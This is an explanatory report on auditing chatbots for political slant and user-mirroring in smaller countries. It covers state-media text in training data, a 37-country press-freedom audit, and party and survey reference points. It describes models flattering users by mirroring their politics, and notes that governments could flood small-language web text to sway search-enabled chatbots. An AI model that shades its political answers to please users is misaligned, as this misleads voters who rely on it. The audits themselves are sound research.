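# Testing AI chatbots for political slant and user-mirroring outside the US and UK

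## What these audits measure and why the country matters

A political audit of an AI chatbot tests how it answers questions about parties, policies and elections. The auditor is usually an academic group, sometimes a regulator or a campaigning organisation. It puts a fixed set of questions to one or more chatbots, scores the answers, and compares the scores with something outside the chatbot, such as the recorded positions of real parties. Most audits use American or British questions in English. Fewer cover other countries, including Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Hungary.

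People in those countries do ask chatbots about politics. The University of Copenhagen's press release on chatbot voting advice, *Researchers* (2026), describes Danes turning to AI for political questions, especially at election time. There is some evidence that the answers can influence voters. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which talking to a model that argued for a candidate could shift voting intentions more than conventional campaign advertisements did.

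Auditors look for slant and user-mirroring. Slant is a model's consistent tendency to favour one political side, party or government when the user gives no sign of their own politics. User-mirroring is a shift in a model's political answers towards the views or identity the user has shown. It is the political form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls much the same thing "perspective sycophancy", and *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls it "ideological mimicry".

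An auditor measures slant in a baseline condition, where the conversation contains no information about the user. The auditor then measures mirroring by adding a user cue, which is anything in the conversation that signals the user's politics, such as a party, an ideology or an argument for one side. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates users who state their identity from users who state their opinions, since a model may react strongly to one kind of cue and hardly at all to the other.

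### Where slant and mirroring could come from

A chatbot runs on a language model. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, describes both stages, including the hired crowd workers who choose which answers they prefer.

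Chatbots could pick up political slant from their training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of the documents used to train three openly published models and had two other language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents were labelled left- or right-leaning. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, with ratios between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The post-training data contained less political material but was more imbalanced, with ratios up to about six to one. The researchers then tested the models on 239 policy statements and compared their stances on eight policy issues with those in the documents. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would mean the patterns matched perfectly.

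That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pre-training collections also resemble one another almost perfectly in political stance (0.96). A model would probably correlate with a rival's data about as well as with its own. Ceron and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation cannot show that changing the text would change the model. They analysed only English documents.

Researchers also disagree about when the slant appears. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study set in Switzerland, cites work in which models start near the centre and move left during instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Ceron and colleagues find that most models already lean left before any post-training, though more weakly. Both findings could be right, because an untuned model follows instructions badly and contradicts itself, and contradictory answers average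 out near the middle.

For mirroring, the more likely source is the training on human preferences. Raters compare answers, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers raters will like, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that earn a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more agreeable. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for the procedure.) In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose, to simplify, that all answers agreeing with the user earn one reward and all answers correcting the user earn another. Then:

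new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × reward gap)

If β times the gap equals 1, a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 2% of the time will rise only to about 5%. So training moves a model most where it previously agreed about half the time.

Raters need not be partisan for a chatbot to learn to mirror its users. If they like answers that side with the person asking, they will reward left-wing answers to left-wing prompts and right-wing answers to right-wing ones, even when the pool of raters is politically balanced. When Shapira and colleagues scored answers with public reward models, agreeing with the user scored higher than correcting them on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The prompts were factual questions on which the user held a false belief. The share might well be higher for political questions, since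 many have no correct answer to weigh against agreement, but the experiment did not cover them.

Post-training can also counteract both faults. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

### One set of questions, three users

Suppose an auditor scores answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) and asks the same questions three times, once as a user who gives no political leaning, once as a user who says they are left-wing, and once as a user who says they are right-wing. Here are three invented models.

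| | Undeclared user | Left-wing user | Right-wing user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Model B | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Model C | −4 | −6 | +3 |

A model's slant is its score when users don't declare their politics, and its mirroring is the gap between its scores for left-wing and right-wing users. Model A is slanted but doesn't mirror its users, so its gap is 0. Model B has a centred baseline but mirrors its users, with a gap of 10. Model C is slanted and also mirrors its users, with a gap of 9.

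An audit that tests only an undeclared user would pass Model B, although neither of its declared users gets a centred answer. It would also score A and C the same, although a right-wing user would get very different answers from them. Averaging C's scores for its two declared users gives −1.5, which understates its slant. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should measure a model's baseline stance and its susceptibility to cues separately. Soares and colleagues did so in Brazil with 21 models, all of which mirrored users to some degree.

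The results in the undeclared column may also include some mirroring. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 30 strongly partisan American survey questions and asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the user, the models 75% of the time named the answer that Democrats favour. When asked who the questioner was likely to be, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Part of a measured left slant may therefore be mirroring of the presumed questioner. How large a part is hard to say, because a model with a left slant of its own might also guess that other people want left-wing answers. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies as evidence of how models behave, and are wary of reading them as reports of the models' internal processes.

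Even the wording of a question can be a cue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". Models whose weights anyone can download changed sides in 16.9% of matched pairs, and closed commercial models did so in 4.2%. A baseline condition is therefore best thought of as having as few cues as the auditor can manage, rather than none.

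### When one line from left to right is not enough

A score of −4 is easy to interpret in the United States, where there is a large party towards each end of the scale. Törnberg and Schimmel could score a survey answer by whether it was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. That comparison doesn't work in a country with six or ten parties in parliament. The centre isn't neutral there either, because a party usually campaigns from it, and a chatbot that always gives the moderate answer favours that party.

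Having many parties can also help the auditor. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* treats Switzerland's six major parties as an advantage because they spread out along a well-defined left-right axis, allowing finer measurement than two American parties do. But this requires a clear definition of left and right, and Soares and colleagues point out that the meanings vary by country. Before writing any questions, they defined the left in Brazil as favoring state intervention, redistribution and social equality, and the right as favoring markets, fiscal restraint and social conservatism.

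In some countries, the main political division is over something other than left-right economics. Belgium's parties mostly divide by language, Lebanon's largely by religious community, and Taiwan's by their attitude to China. In Latvia, language and attitudes to Russia matter a great deal. If two Latvian parties had identical policies on tax and welfare, but one was hostile to Moscow and the other friendly, a left-right scale built on economic questions would give them the same score. A chatbot could recommend the hostile party to every voter who asked, and an audit using that scale would find no slant.

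A party in a coalition government votes for compromises it campaigned against, so its voting record and its manifesto can imply different positions, and an auditor has to choose between them. Voters in such systems also choose parties for reasons that policy scales don't measure, such as to keep another party out of the cabinet.

User cues also transfer poorly to other countries. The cue that Törnberg and Schimmel used begins "As a conservative Republican", which lets a model infer the user's likely views on guns, taxes, abortion and immigration. Few countries have a phrase that signals so many views. Where politics divides along language lines, the language of the question may also be a cue. If a model takes a question typed in Russian in Riga as a sign of the user's politics, the auditor has no cue-free baseline.

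Political scientists have built two kinds of tool that cope better with many parties, and auditors use both, though the choice between them can change the result. A voting advice application is a public questionnaire, such as StemWijzer in the Netherlands or Wahl-O-Mat in Germany, that compares a voter's answers to policy statements with the documented positions of parties or candidates. An auditor can put the same statements to a chatbot and see which party's positions its answers most resemble. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from applications in seven European countries. One statement proposed free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. In an expert survey, political scientists place the parties on scales. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, a long-running survey of this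 kind, to plot models and parties together in two dimensions. A second dimension can separate parties that a single line lumps together, if it reflects a divide the country argues about.

### What makes a country "small"

For these audits, a country is small if models have little training text in its languages or about its politics, if it has few opinion surveys and voting advice applications to check a model against, and if developers give it little attention. Population is a poor guide to size in this sense, since Nepal has about five times as many people as Denmark but far less training text, reference data and developer attention.

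One example of the gap in developers' attention is the political bias test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which the company drew from major US party platforms and from cultural disputes. OpenAI said early results suggested that the framework generalises globally, but gave no figures. It claimed only that the kinds of bias, such as one-sided coverage or the model offering its own opinions, looked consistent across regions. The amount of each kind could still differ between countries.

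Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness, meaning that they help equally well with matched requests from opposing sides. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had focused on US politics and had not assessed other countries. In June 2026 it was still reporting results from a test of the same size and design. Its routine single-turn safety tests, which concern harmful requests more than political opinions, are not limited to English. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran them in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but not in Portuguese, German, Latvian or Nepali.

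Election features follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces live vote counts inside ChatGPT for the United States and Brazil. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) announces a banner pointing voters to reliable information, first in the United States, then in Brazil, and perhaps later in other countries.

Brazil and Germany, both large countries, are the best-tested outside the US and UK. But even for Brazil, ChatGPT simulates public opinion imperfectly. Soares and colleagues cite research in which its simulations matched real surveys much better in the United States than in Brazil, Japan or South Africa.

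Whether results from Brazil or Germany hold for Latvia or Nepal is an open question. Preference training is not specific to any country, so there is reason to expect mirroring everywhere. It might even be stronger in countries that a model has little information about, because the model may start out undecided on their politics, and the training moves undecided models furthest. But a model can only mirror a party's supporter if it has some information about what the party stands for. Without it, the cue may have no effect, or the model may infer the party's positions from its name. That would be risky in Nepal, where parties with "communist" in their names have shared governments with the centrist Nepali Congress.

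## How the available text in a language shapes political answers

A government that controls its country's newspapers has some influence over what a chatbot learns about that country. Newspapers publish text, other websites copy it, a crawler collects the pages, and a developer trains a model on them. When someone asks about the country in its own language, the model tends to draw most heavily on text in that language. Researchers have examined most of these steps, mainly for China. For smaller countries, the government's influence depends largely on how much other text exists in the language.

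### How much text there is

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is one of the largest sources of training text. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". English made up 40.58% of the pages in its July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), which also gives the Turkish, Persian and Arabic figures below. The other figures come from *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for testing models in many languages. Both give 0.65% for Arabic, so their figures are probably comparable.

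| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | English pages for each page in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 1.35% | 30 |
| Czech | 1.15% | 35 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 37 |
| Korean | 0.84% | 48 |
| Persian | 0.70% | 58 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 62 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.013% | about 3,100 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | about 4,100 |
| Khmer | 0.009% | about 4,500 |

These shares have little to do with how many people speak a language. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts Arabic at 4.1% of the world's speakers and German at 1.6%, yet German has about eight times as many pages. Tagalog ranks so low because Filipinos mostly use English online. A model's training data may therefore include plenty of text about Philippine politics but very little of it in Tagalog.

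Page shares are only a rough guide to what a model trains on, since pages differ in length and developers select among them. The open model *Apertus* (2025) was trained on data from FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection with 134 million documents in Dutch and 63 million in Czech. Its developers kept only the best-quality 10% or 33% of documents in 20 well-supplied languages, including Danish and Hungarian, and sampled at random, without a quality filter, in all the others. Even a quality filter wouldn't necessarily remove propaganda, which is often well edited.

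The finished models probably lean towards English too. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix of languages in models' training data by having the models generate random text and counting the languages in it. English dominated the output, which the paper assumes resembles the training data.

In a language with little text online, a single state news agency could supply a large share of it. In a crawl of two billion pages, Khmer's 0.009% would be 180,000 pages. An agency publishing 50 stories a day would produce about 18,000 a year, equal to a tenth of the Khmer pages. The same output in English would equal about 0.002% of 800 million pages.

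### State-scripted news in a Chinese training set

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace how press content reaches chatbots. It consists of six studies, five of them about China.

For the first study, the team collected what it calls state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state has scripted or curated. It gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. The team then looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl that includes about 189 million Chinese-language documents. It scored pairs of documents from 0 to 1 by their overlap in five-word sequences and counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research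 assistants read a sample of pairs that scored just above 0.2. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was higher among documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

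Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in an LLM training set. But the two shares were measured differently. The state-media figure, 1.64%, counts documents that share wording with state media, wherever they appeared, while the Wikipedia figure, 0.0402%, counts only documents with a Wikipedia web address. A blog post copied from a scripted article would count toward the state's total, but one copied from Wikipedia would not count toward Wikipedia's. When the team also matched Wikipedia by wording, its share rose to 0.13%, which gives a fairer but still large ratio of about 12.

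Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every official Chinese domain would therefore leave most of this text in place.

CulturaX is public, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't disclose their training data. The second study therefore tested what commercial models had memorised. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced a close copy of the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had seen the wording, but weaker evidence that they had seen the original articles,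 because official slogans circulate widely.

### Adding the text to an open model

Finding the text in the training data doesn't show that it changes any answers. For the third study, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, which anyone can download and which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or general web text with the state-coordinated documents removed. They then gave each version the same English-language training in following instructions. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers), GPT-4o, compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers.

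After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that "China is a democratic country", while the version trained on general web text still described China as an autocratic state.

Even so, all three sets made the model more favourable to the government, scripted news most of all, so part of the shift seems to come from training on Chinese text of any kind. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in other languages, including English, and especially in those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

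A journal referee objected that a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda doesn't represent a commercial model well, because commercial models are trained on propaganda mixed with neutral and critical text. The team agreed that the experiment is only suggestive, but pointed out that two of the three sets of text weren't scripted propaganda. It also acknowledged that text has a stronger effect when it comes late in training, as the Chinese text did here. The experiment shows that text alone can produce the effect, even if no developer wants a pro-government chatbot, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in ChatGPT.

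### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models absorbed the same text, they should speak better of China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same prompt in Chinese and English. The team translated the answers so that both were in one language and the assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

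The team then repeated the test with LLM judges and more models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The larger models still showed the gap. Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in several models, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

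These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model that added one polite adjective to every Chinese answer could score close to 100%. The autocracy example shows that the answers can directly contradict each other, but that example came from the retrained Llama model.

In the fifth study, the team replaced its own questions with real ones that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, taking 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap remained, though a referee noted that people who donate their conversations may not be typical users. In half of the political requests in the team's sample, users asked ChatGPT to write something, usually a school essay or a work document, so the model's phrasing could well end up back on the web.

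### The 37-country audit

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They included only countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live, because text in a language spoken in many countries comes from many media systems. Cuba's state press, for example, produces a small part of everything written in Spanish, so a Spanish answer about Cuba would reveal little about Cuban censorship. Most Turkmen speakers live in Turkmenistan, so its press can dominate the Turkmen text a model is trained on.

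The team also dropped languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. That left 37 countries, including Brazil, Denmark, Hungary, Latvia and Nepal. The sample did not include Germany, the Netherlands or any Spanish- or Arabic-speaking country.

For each country, the team put about 134 questions to four models, once in English and once in the national language. LLM judges decided which answer was more favourable to the country, its institutions or its leaders. The team then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100.

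In countries with less press freedom, answers were more often favourable in the national language than in the other language tested. In the freest countries, the two Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat more critical in the national language. Denmark is in the freest group and Latvia is in the next one down. Hungary, Nepal and Brazil are in the middle group, labelled "problematic" in the index. India, Türkiye and Vietnam are in the lowest group.

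This is a correlation across 37 countries, and nobody assigned those countries their press laws. Countries with a censored press also tend to differ from the others in wealth, in how much people write online and in how well models handle their languages. The team could rule out some alternatives:

- **General cheerfulness.** A model might simply be more positive in some languages. But when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. Languages of less free countries did show some extra warmth towards China.
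- **The English side of the comparison.** English-language writing about Turkmenistan may be unusually harsh, which would make the Turkmen answers look kind. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.
- **The choice of index.** Other measures of censorship and free expression produced much the same pattern.

These findings do not distinguish the effect of propaganda from the effect of missing criticism. A free press publishes a lot of bad news about its own government, so a model trained on it could become more critical of that government even if state media elsewhere played no part. Both explanations involve the training text, but they suggest different remedies, because filtering out propaganda would not supply the critical reporting that censors prevented.

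The audit measures slant towards a state and its institutions more than slant towards a governing party, and it doesn't measure left-right slant at all. For a typical country, 84 questions concerned institutions, 36 leaders and 15 the country itself. A model that describes a parliament favourably doesn't necessarily favour the party that controls it. On the questions about leaders, the link with press freedom was much weaker, and the Claude models showed hardly any.

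The paper's four models were close to retirement by the time it appeared, so the team reran the analyses on newer ones. The chart in Good Authority shows that the link with press freedom is still there for GPT-5.5, then the latest ChatGPT model. The chart covers 38 countries. The extra one is probably China, which the project's web page *Cross-National Audit* describes as a reference point added to the 37, using data from the separate Chinese-English audit.

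The sizes of the old and new gaps aren't directly comparable, though. For GPT-5.5, the team averaged the verdicts of six LLM judges, while the paper used one judge per model family. The team also excluded questions that a model refused to answer, which the paper had included. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its results cover only the questions it answered.

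### Models built in different countries

All the models in the original 37-country audit came from two American companies. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. In a new conversation, the same model then rated on a five-point scale how positive its description was. The researchers labelled the figures with 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union, and compared average ratings for each tag.

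The models' ratings of political figures varied with both the language of the answer and the model's region of origin. In Chinese, models rated figures who favoured China higher and its critics lower. In Russian, they favoured figures sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union. Results in English, French and Spanish were similar, with higher ratings for advocates of human rights, equality and minorities. The differences between regions of origin broadly resembled the differences between their languages. Ratings differed most when language and origin matched. American models answering in English gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

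Several of these models were built for particular languages. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, are for Arabic. They differed most from the rest, giving lower ratings to figures associated with human rights and equality. Teuken, a German model intended to reflect European values, was at the opposite, progressive end in French and Spanish. National-language models do seem to differ politically, but this evidence is too weak to show why. Jais, Silma and Teuken are all much smaller than the leading American models. Each model also rated its own text, so a difference could come from how it describes people or from how it uses the rating scale.

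Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments may want home-grown models that reflect local views, especially where little text exists in the main language. Such a model would probably rely more on the national press than ChatGPT does. That could suit Denmark, but in a country with a censored press it might strengthen the effect that Waight and colleagues measured.

### Other explanations for the differences

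Training text in a language can't explain all the differences between models' political answers. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok to figures who stressed national sovereignty. Differences this large within one language can only come from developers' choices, either in selecting data or in post-training. Alibaba's and Baidu's models differed in a similar way in Chinese, with Baidu's closer to China and Russia. Waight and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in English as well as Chinese, which looks more like the developer's influence than the language's. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

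Preference training could also create a gap between languages if it teaches a model to match users' presumed views, and so to give more patriotic answers to people who write in Chinese. The Llama experiment shows that a pro-government shift can appear without this mirroring, after instruction training in English alone. But mirroring may still contribute to the gap in commercial models. An auditor could test for it by asking questions in English as a user who says they live in Beijing, and in Chinese as a user who says they grew up in Chicago. If the stated background changed the answers more than the language did, mirroring would be the better explanation.

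Translation can change the tone of an answer, but it is a smaller worry. Waight and colleagues had each pair of answers judged in both languages. The GPT results barely changed, though the gaps for the Claude models were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language. To explain the pattern, translation errors would also have to make answers more favorable to governments specifically where the press is less free. That seems unlikely, though the weakest translations may well be in the languages of some of those countries, such as Turkmen. Some of the difference between languages is also random variation in the answers.

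Vaccination schedules provide a test that doesn't depend on tone. Waight and colleagues asked models in 56 languages at what age children should receive particular vaccines, and compared the answers with the official schedules of 59 countries. Their results suggest that the more a language is concentrated in one country, the more likely a model is to give that country's schedule. Neither flattery nor a judge's subjective opinion can account for this, because the answers are ages that can be checked against the schedules.

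Live web search gives propaganda another route into a chatbot's answers. A chatbot that searches the web reads pages when a question is asked, so a new article can affect the answer without being in the training data. This can help, for instance when a party is too new for the model to know about, but it can also go wrong in a small language, where one publisher may supply most of the pages that match a query. With machine translation, a foreign government could cheaply fill a site with thousands of articles in Latvian. The Good Authority article reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but predicts that they will try.

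Llama 2 had no web access, so search can't explain the pre-training result. For current chatbots, an auditor would need to ask each question with search on and then off, and record the pages the chatbot cites. If a slanted answer appears only with search on, the auditor would first check whether the cited pages have the same slant.

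## What a model's position is compared with

Waight and colleagues compared a model's answers in one language with its answers in another. This comparison can show that the answers differ, but not which one is slanted, if either is. To determine that, an auditor needs an external reference point. The choice matters because the same model can look left-wing against one reference point and centrist against another.

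### Imported tests

The Political Compass is a British website, launched in 2001, that places people on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. It requires no local data, so an auditor can use it anywhere. It may also be good enough for comparing models with each other. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites work in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and prompt phrasing explained less than 2%.

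The Political Compass is much weaker as evidence of slant. Its zero point is where the website's makers put it, and Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that nobody argues it is neutral. The test also assumes that opinions combine as they do in English-speaking countries. Freitas, Borges and Borges (2026) point out in *Modelos de linguagem e viés político* (Language models and political bias) that many Brazilians combine conservative morals with support for a large state role in the economy. Their feelings about the Workers' Party also shape their votes more than left-right ideology does. A model that copied a typical Brazilian's views exactly could therefore look biased on the Compass.

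The scores also move for reasons that have little to do with politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that prompt phrasing and further training can shift them significantly, and that training on politically neutral text shifts them no differently from training on political text. This seems to conflict with the 2% figure, though both could be right if the ranking of models is steadier than their exact positions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scores also change with the language of the prompt. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes that in any multiple-choice test models may favour an option for its place in the list, and that their answers to political surveys can look random once researchers correct for this.

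### Party positions

Voting advice applications avoid the arbitrary zero point, but someone has to collect the parties' positions. The EU&I project did this for national parties across the EU before the 2024 European elections. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) describes the project's questionnaire of 30 statements, in which each party's answer comes with an excerpt from its programme or a public statement. An auditor in Latvia can use this material for free, but it doesn't cover parties in countries outside the EU, such as Nepal.

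Germany's Wahl-O-Mat gives two points when the user and the party give the same answer, one point when only one of them is neutral, and none when they give opposite answers. Agreement is the total points as a share of the maximum. Here is an invented example with five statements and three parties.

| Statement | Model | Left Party | Centre Party | Right Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Agree | Agree (2) | Agree (2) | Disagree (0) |
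| Build nuclear power stations | Agree | Disagree (0) | Agree (2) | Agree (2) |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | Agree | Agree (2) | Neutral (1) | Disagree (0) |
| Bring back conscription | Disagree | Disagree (2) | Disagree (2) | Agree (0) |
| Ban short domestic flights | Agree | Agree (2) | Disagree (0) | Disagree (0) |
| Agreement | | 80% | 70% | 20% |

The model is closest to the Left Party. If the editors replaced the statement on flights with "Cap the national debt by law", the model, the Centre Party and the Right Party would agree with the new statement, and the Left Party would disagree. The scores would become 60% for the Left Party, 90% for the Centre Party and 40% for the Right Party, so the model would be closest to the Centre Party even though its other answers had not changed.

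Real questionnaires are longer, so each statement affects the result less. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) tested five open models on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European elections. In German, Llama 3 70B, the largest of the newer models, agreed 88.2% with the Greens, 86.8% with the Pirate Party and 21.1% with the far-right AfD. Replacing one of the 38 statements can change the gap between two parties by at most about five percentage points. That could put the Pirates ahead of the Greens, but the AfD would come first only with a very different questionnaire.

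Even a longer list of statements tends to leave out issues on which all the parties agree, because the editors want to separate the parties. If a model disagreed with all the parties on one of those issues, the audit would miss it. Models that won't take a position can also be impossible to score. Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so often in English that Rettenberger and colleagues couldn't score it.

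The formula also matters. Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, has a four-point scale: yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* scores agreement between a model and a party as:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

The average covers the questions and the party's members. Squaring the differences raises the agreement score for hedged answers. If a model answers "rather yes" and a politician "rather no", the difference is 50 and the agreement is 75%, although they are on opposite sides. With plain differences it would be 50%. In this case the choice of formula hardly affected the order of the parties, but 75% agreement under one formula isn't comparable with 75% under another.

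A model that agrees with a party also does not necessarily recommend it. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini the policy preferences of German survey respondents, and it recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did.

### Expert surveys and parliamentary votes

In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, experts rate European parties on two main scales, an economic left-right scale and a cultural one that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. These ratings give an auditor party positions that don't depend on which 38 statements an editor chose. But the experts don't rate policy statements, so the auditor needs a way to convert a model's answers into positions on the scales. *LLM-Ideoplasticity* (2026) does this by projecting models' answers onto expert-survey dimensions.

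*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses votes on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions to place models on the same expert rating scales as parties. The researchers recorded how each party had voted on each motion, then fitted a regression that predicts a party's expert ratings from its votes. They told each model to vote for or against the same motions and used the regression to predict the model's ratings from its votes. To check the method, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from the others. The votes explained between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings.

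New parties may lack an expert rating, a voting record, or both. The Dutch party JA21 had no expert rating, so the researchers estimated one from its votes. Another Dutch party, NSC, did not exist for part of the period, so they gave it the earlier votes of its leader, Pieter Omtzigt. A party that has never sat in parliament would have no votes and, in many cases, no rating.

The paper concludes that models are economically centre-left and culturally progressive, but the Dutch results support only the economic part. On the cultural scale, the progressive Dutch parties score about 1 to 2, while the models score about 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats. These middling scores may reflect inconsistent voting rather than moderate views, since most of the models were small and all are now old. An auditor could test for this by rewording the motions and counting how often each model changes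 its vote.

### Opinion surveys: Brazil

A model may agree with a party and still be far from the public's views, so Freitas and colleagues compared models with ordinary Brazilians. They used the 2022 Brazilian Electoral Study, a national face-to-face survey conducted just after the presidential runoff. In September 2025 they asked versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok 22 of the survey's questions in Portuguese, 50 times each. They averaged each model's 50 answers to a question, converted all the scales to run from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's average was from the public's.

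A single left-right score would have hidden most of the differences between the models and the Brazilian public. The models were more liberal than the average Brazilian on abortion, same-sex marriage and religious teaching in schools, and less punitive on crime. They all agreed completely that courts should be able to stop a government from exceeding its authority, while the Brazilian average was near the middle of the scale. But they were less enthusiastic than the public about Bolsa Família and Auxílio Brasil, two programmes that pay cash to poor families. On the economy as a whole, the models were close to the public, though the survey had only five economic questions, compared with twelve on cultural matters.

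Of the two cash programmes, the models favoured Bolsa Família. Brazilians associate it with Lula, and they associate Auxílio Brasil with Jair Bolsonaro, who introduced it as a replacement. Freitas and colleagues suggest that the models' preference reflects the large body of research in favour of Bolsa Família. It could also reflect a slant towards Lula's party, and comparing the models' answers with a survey of public opinion can't show which explanation is right.

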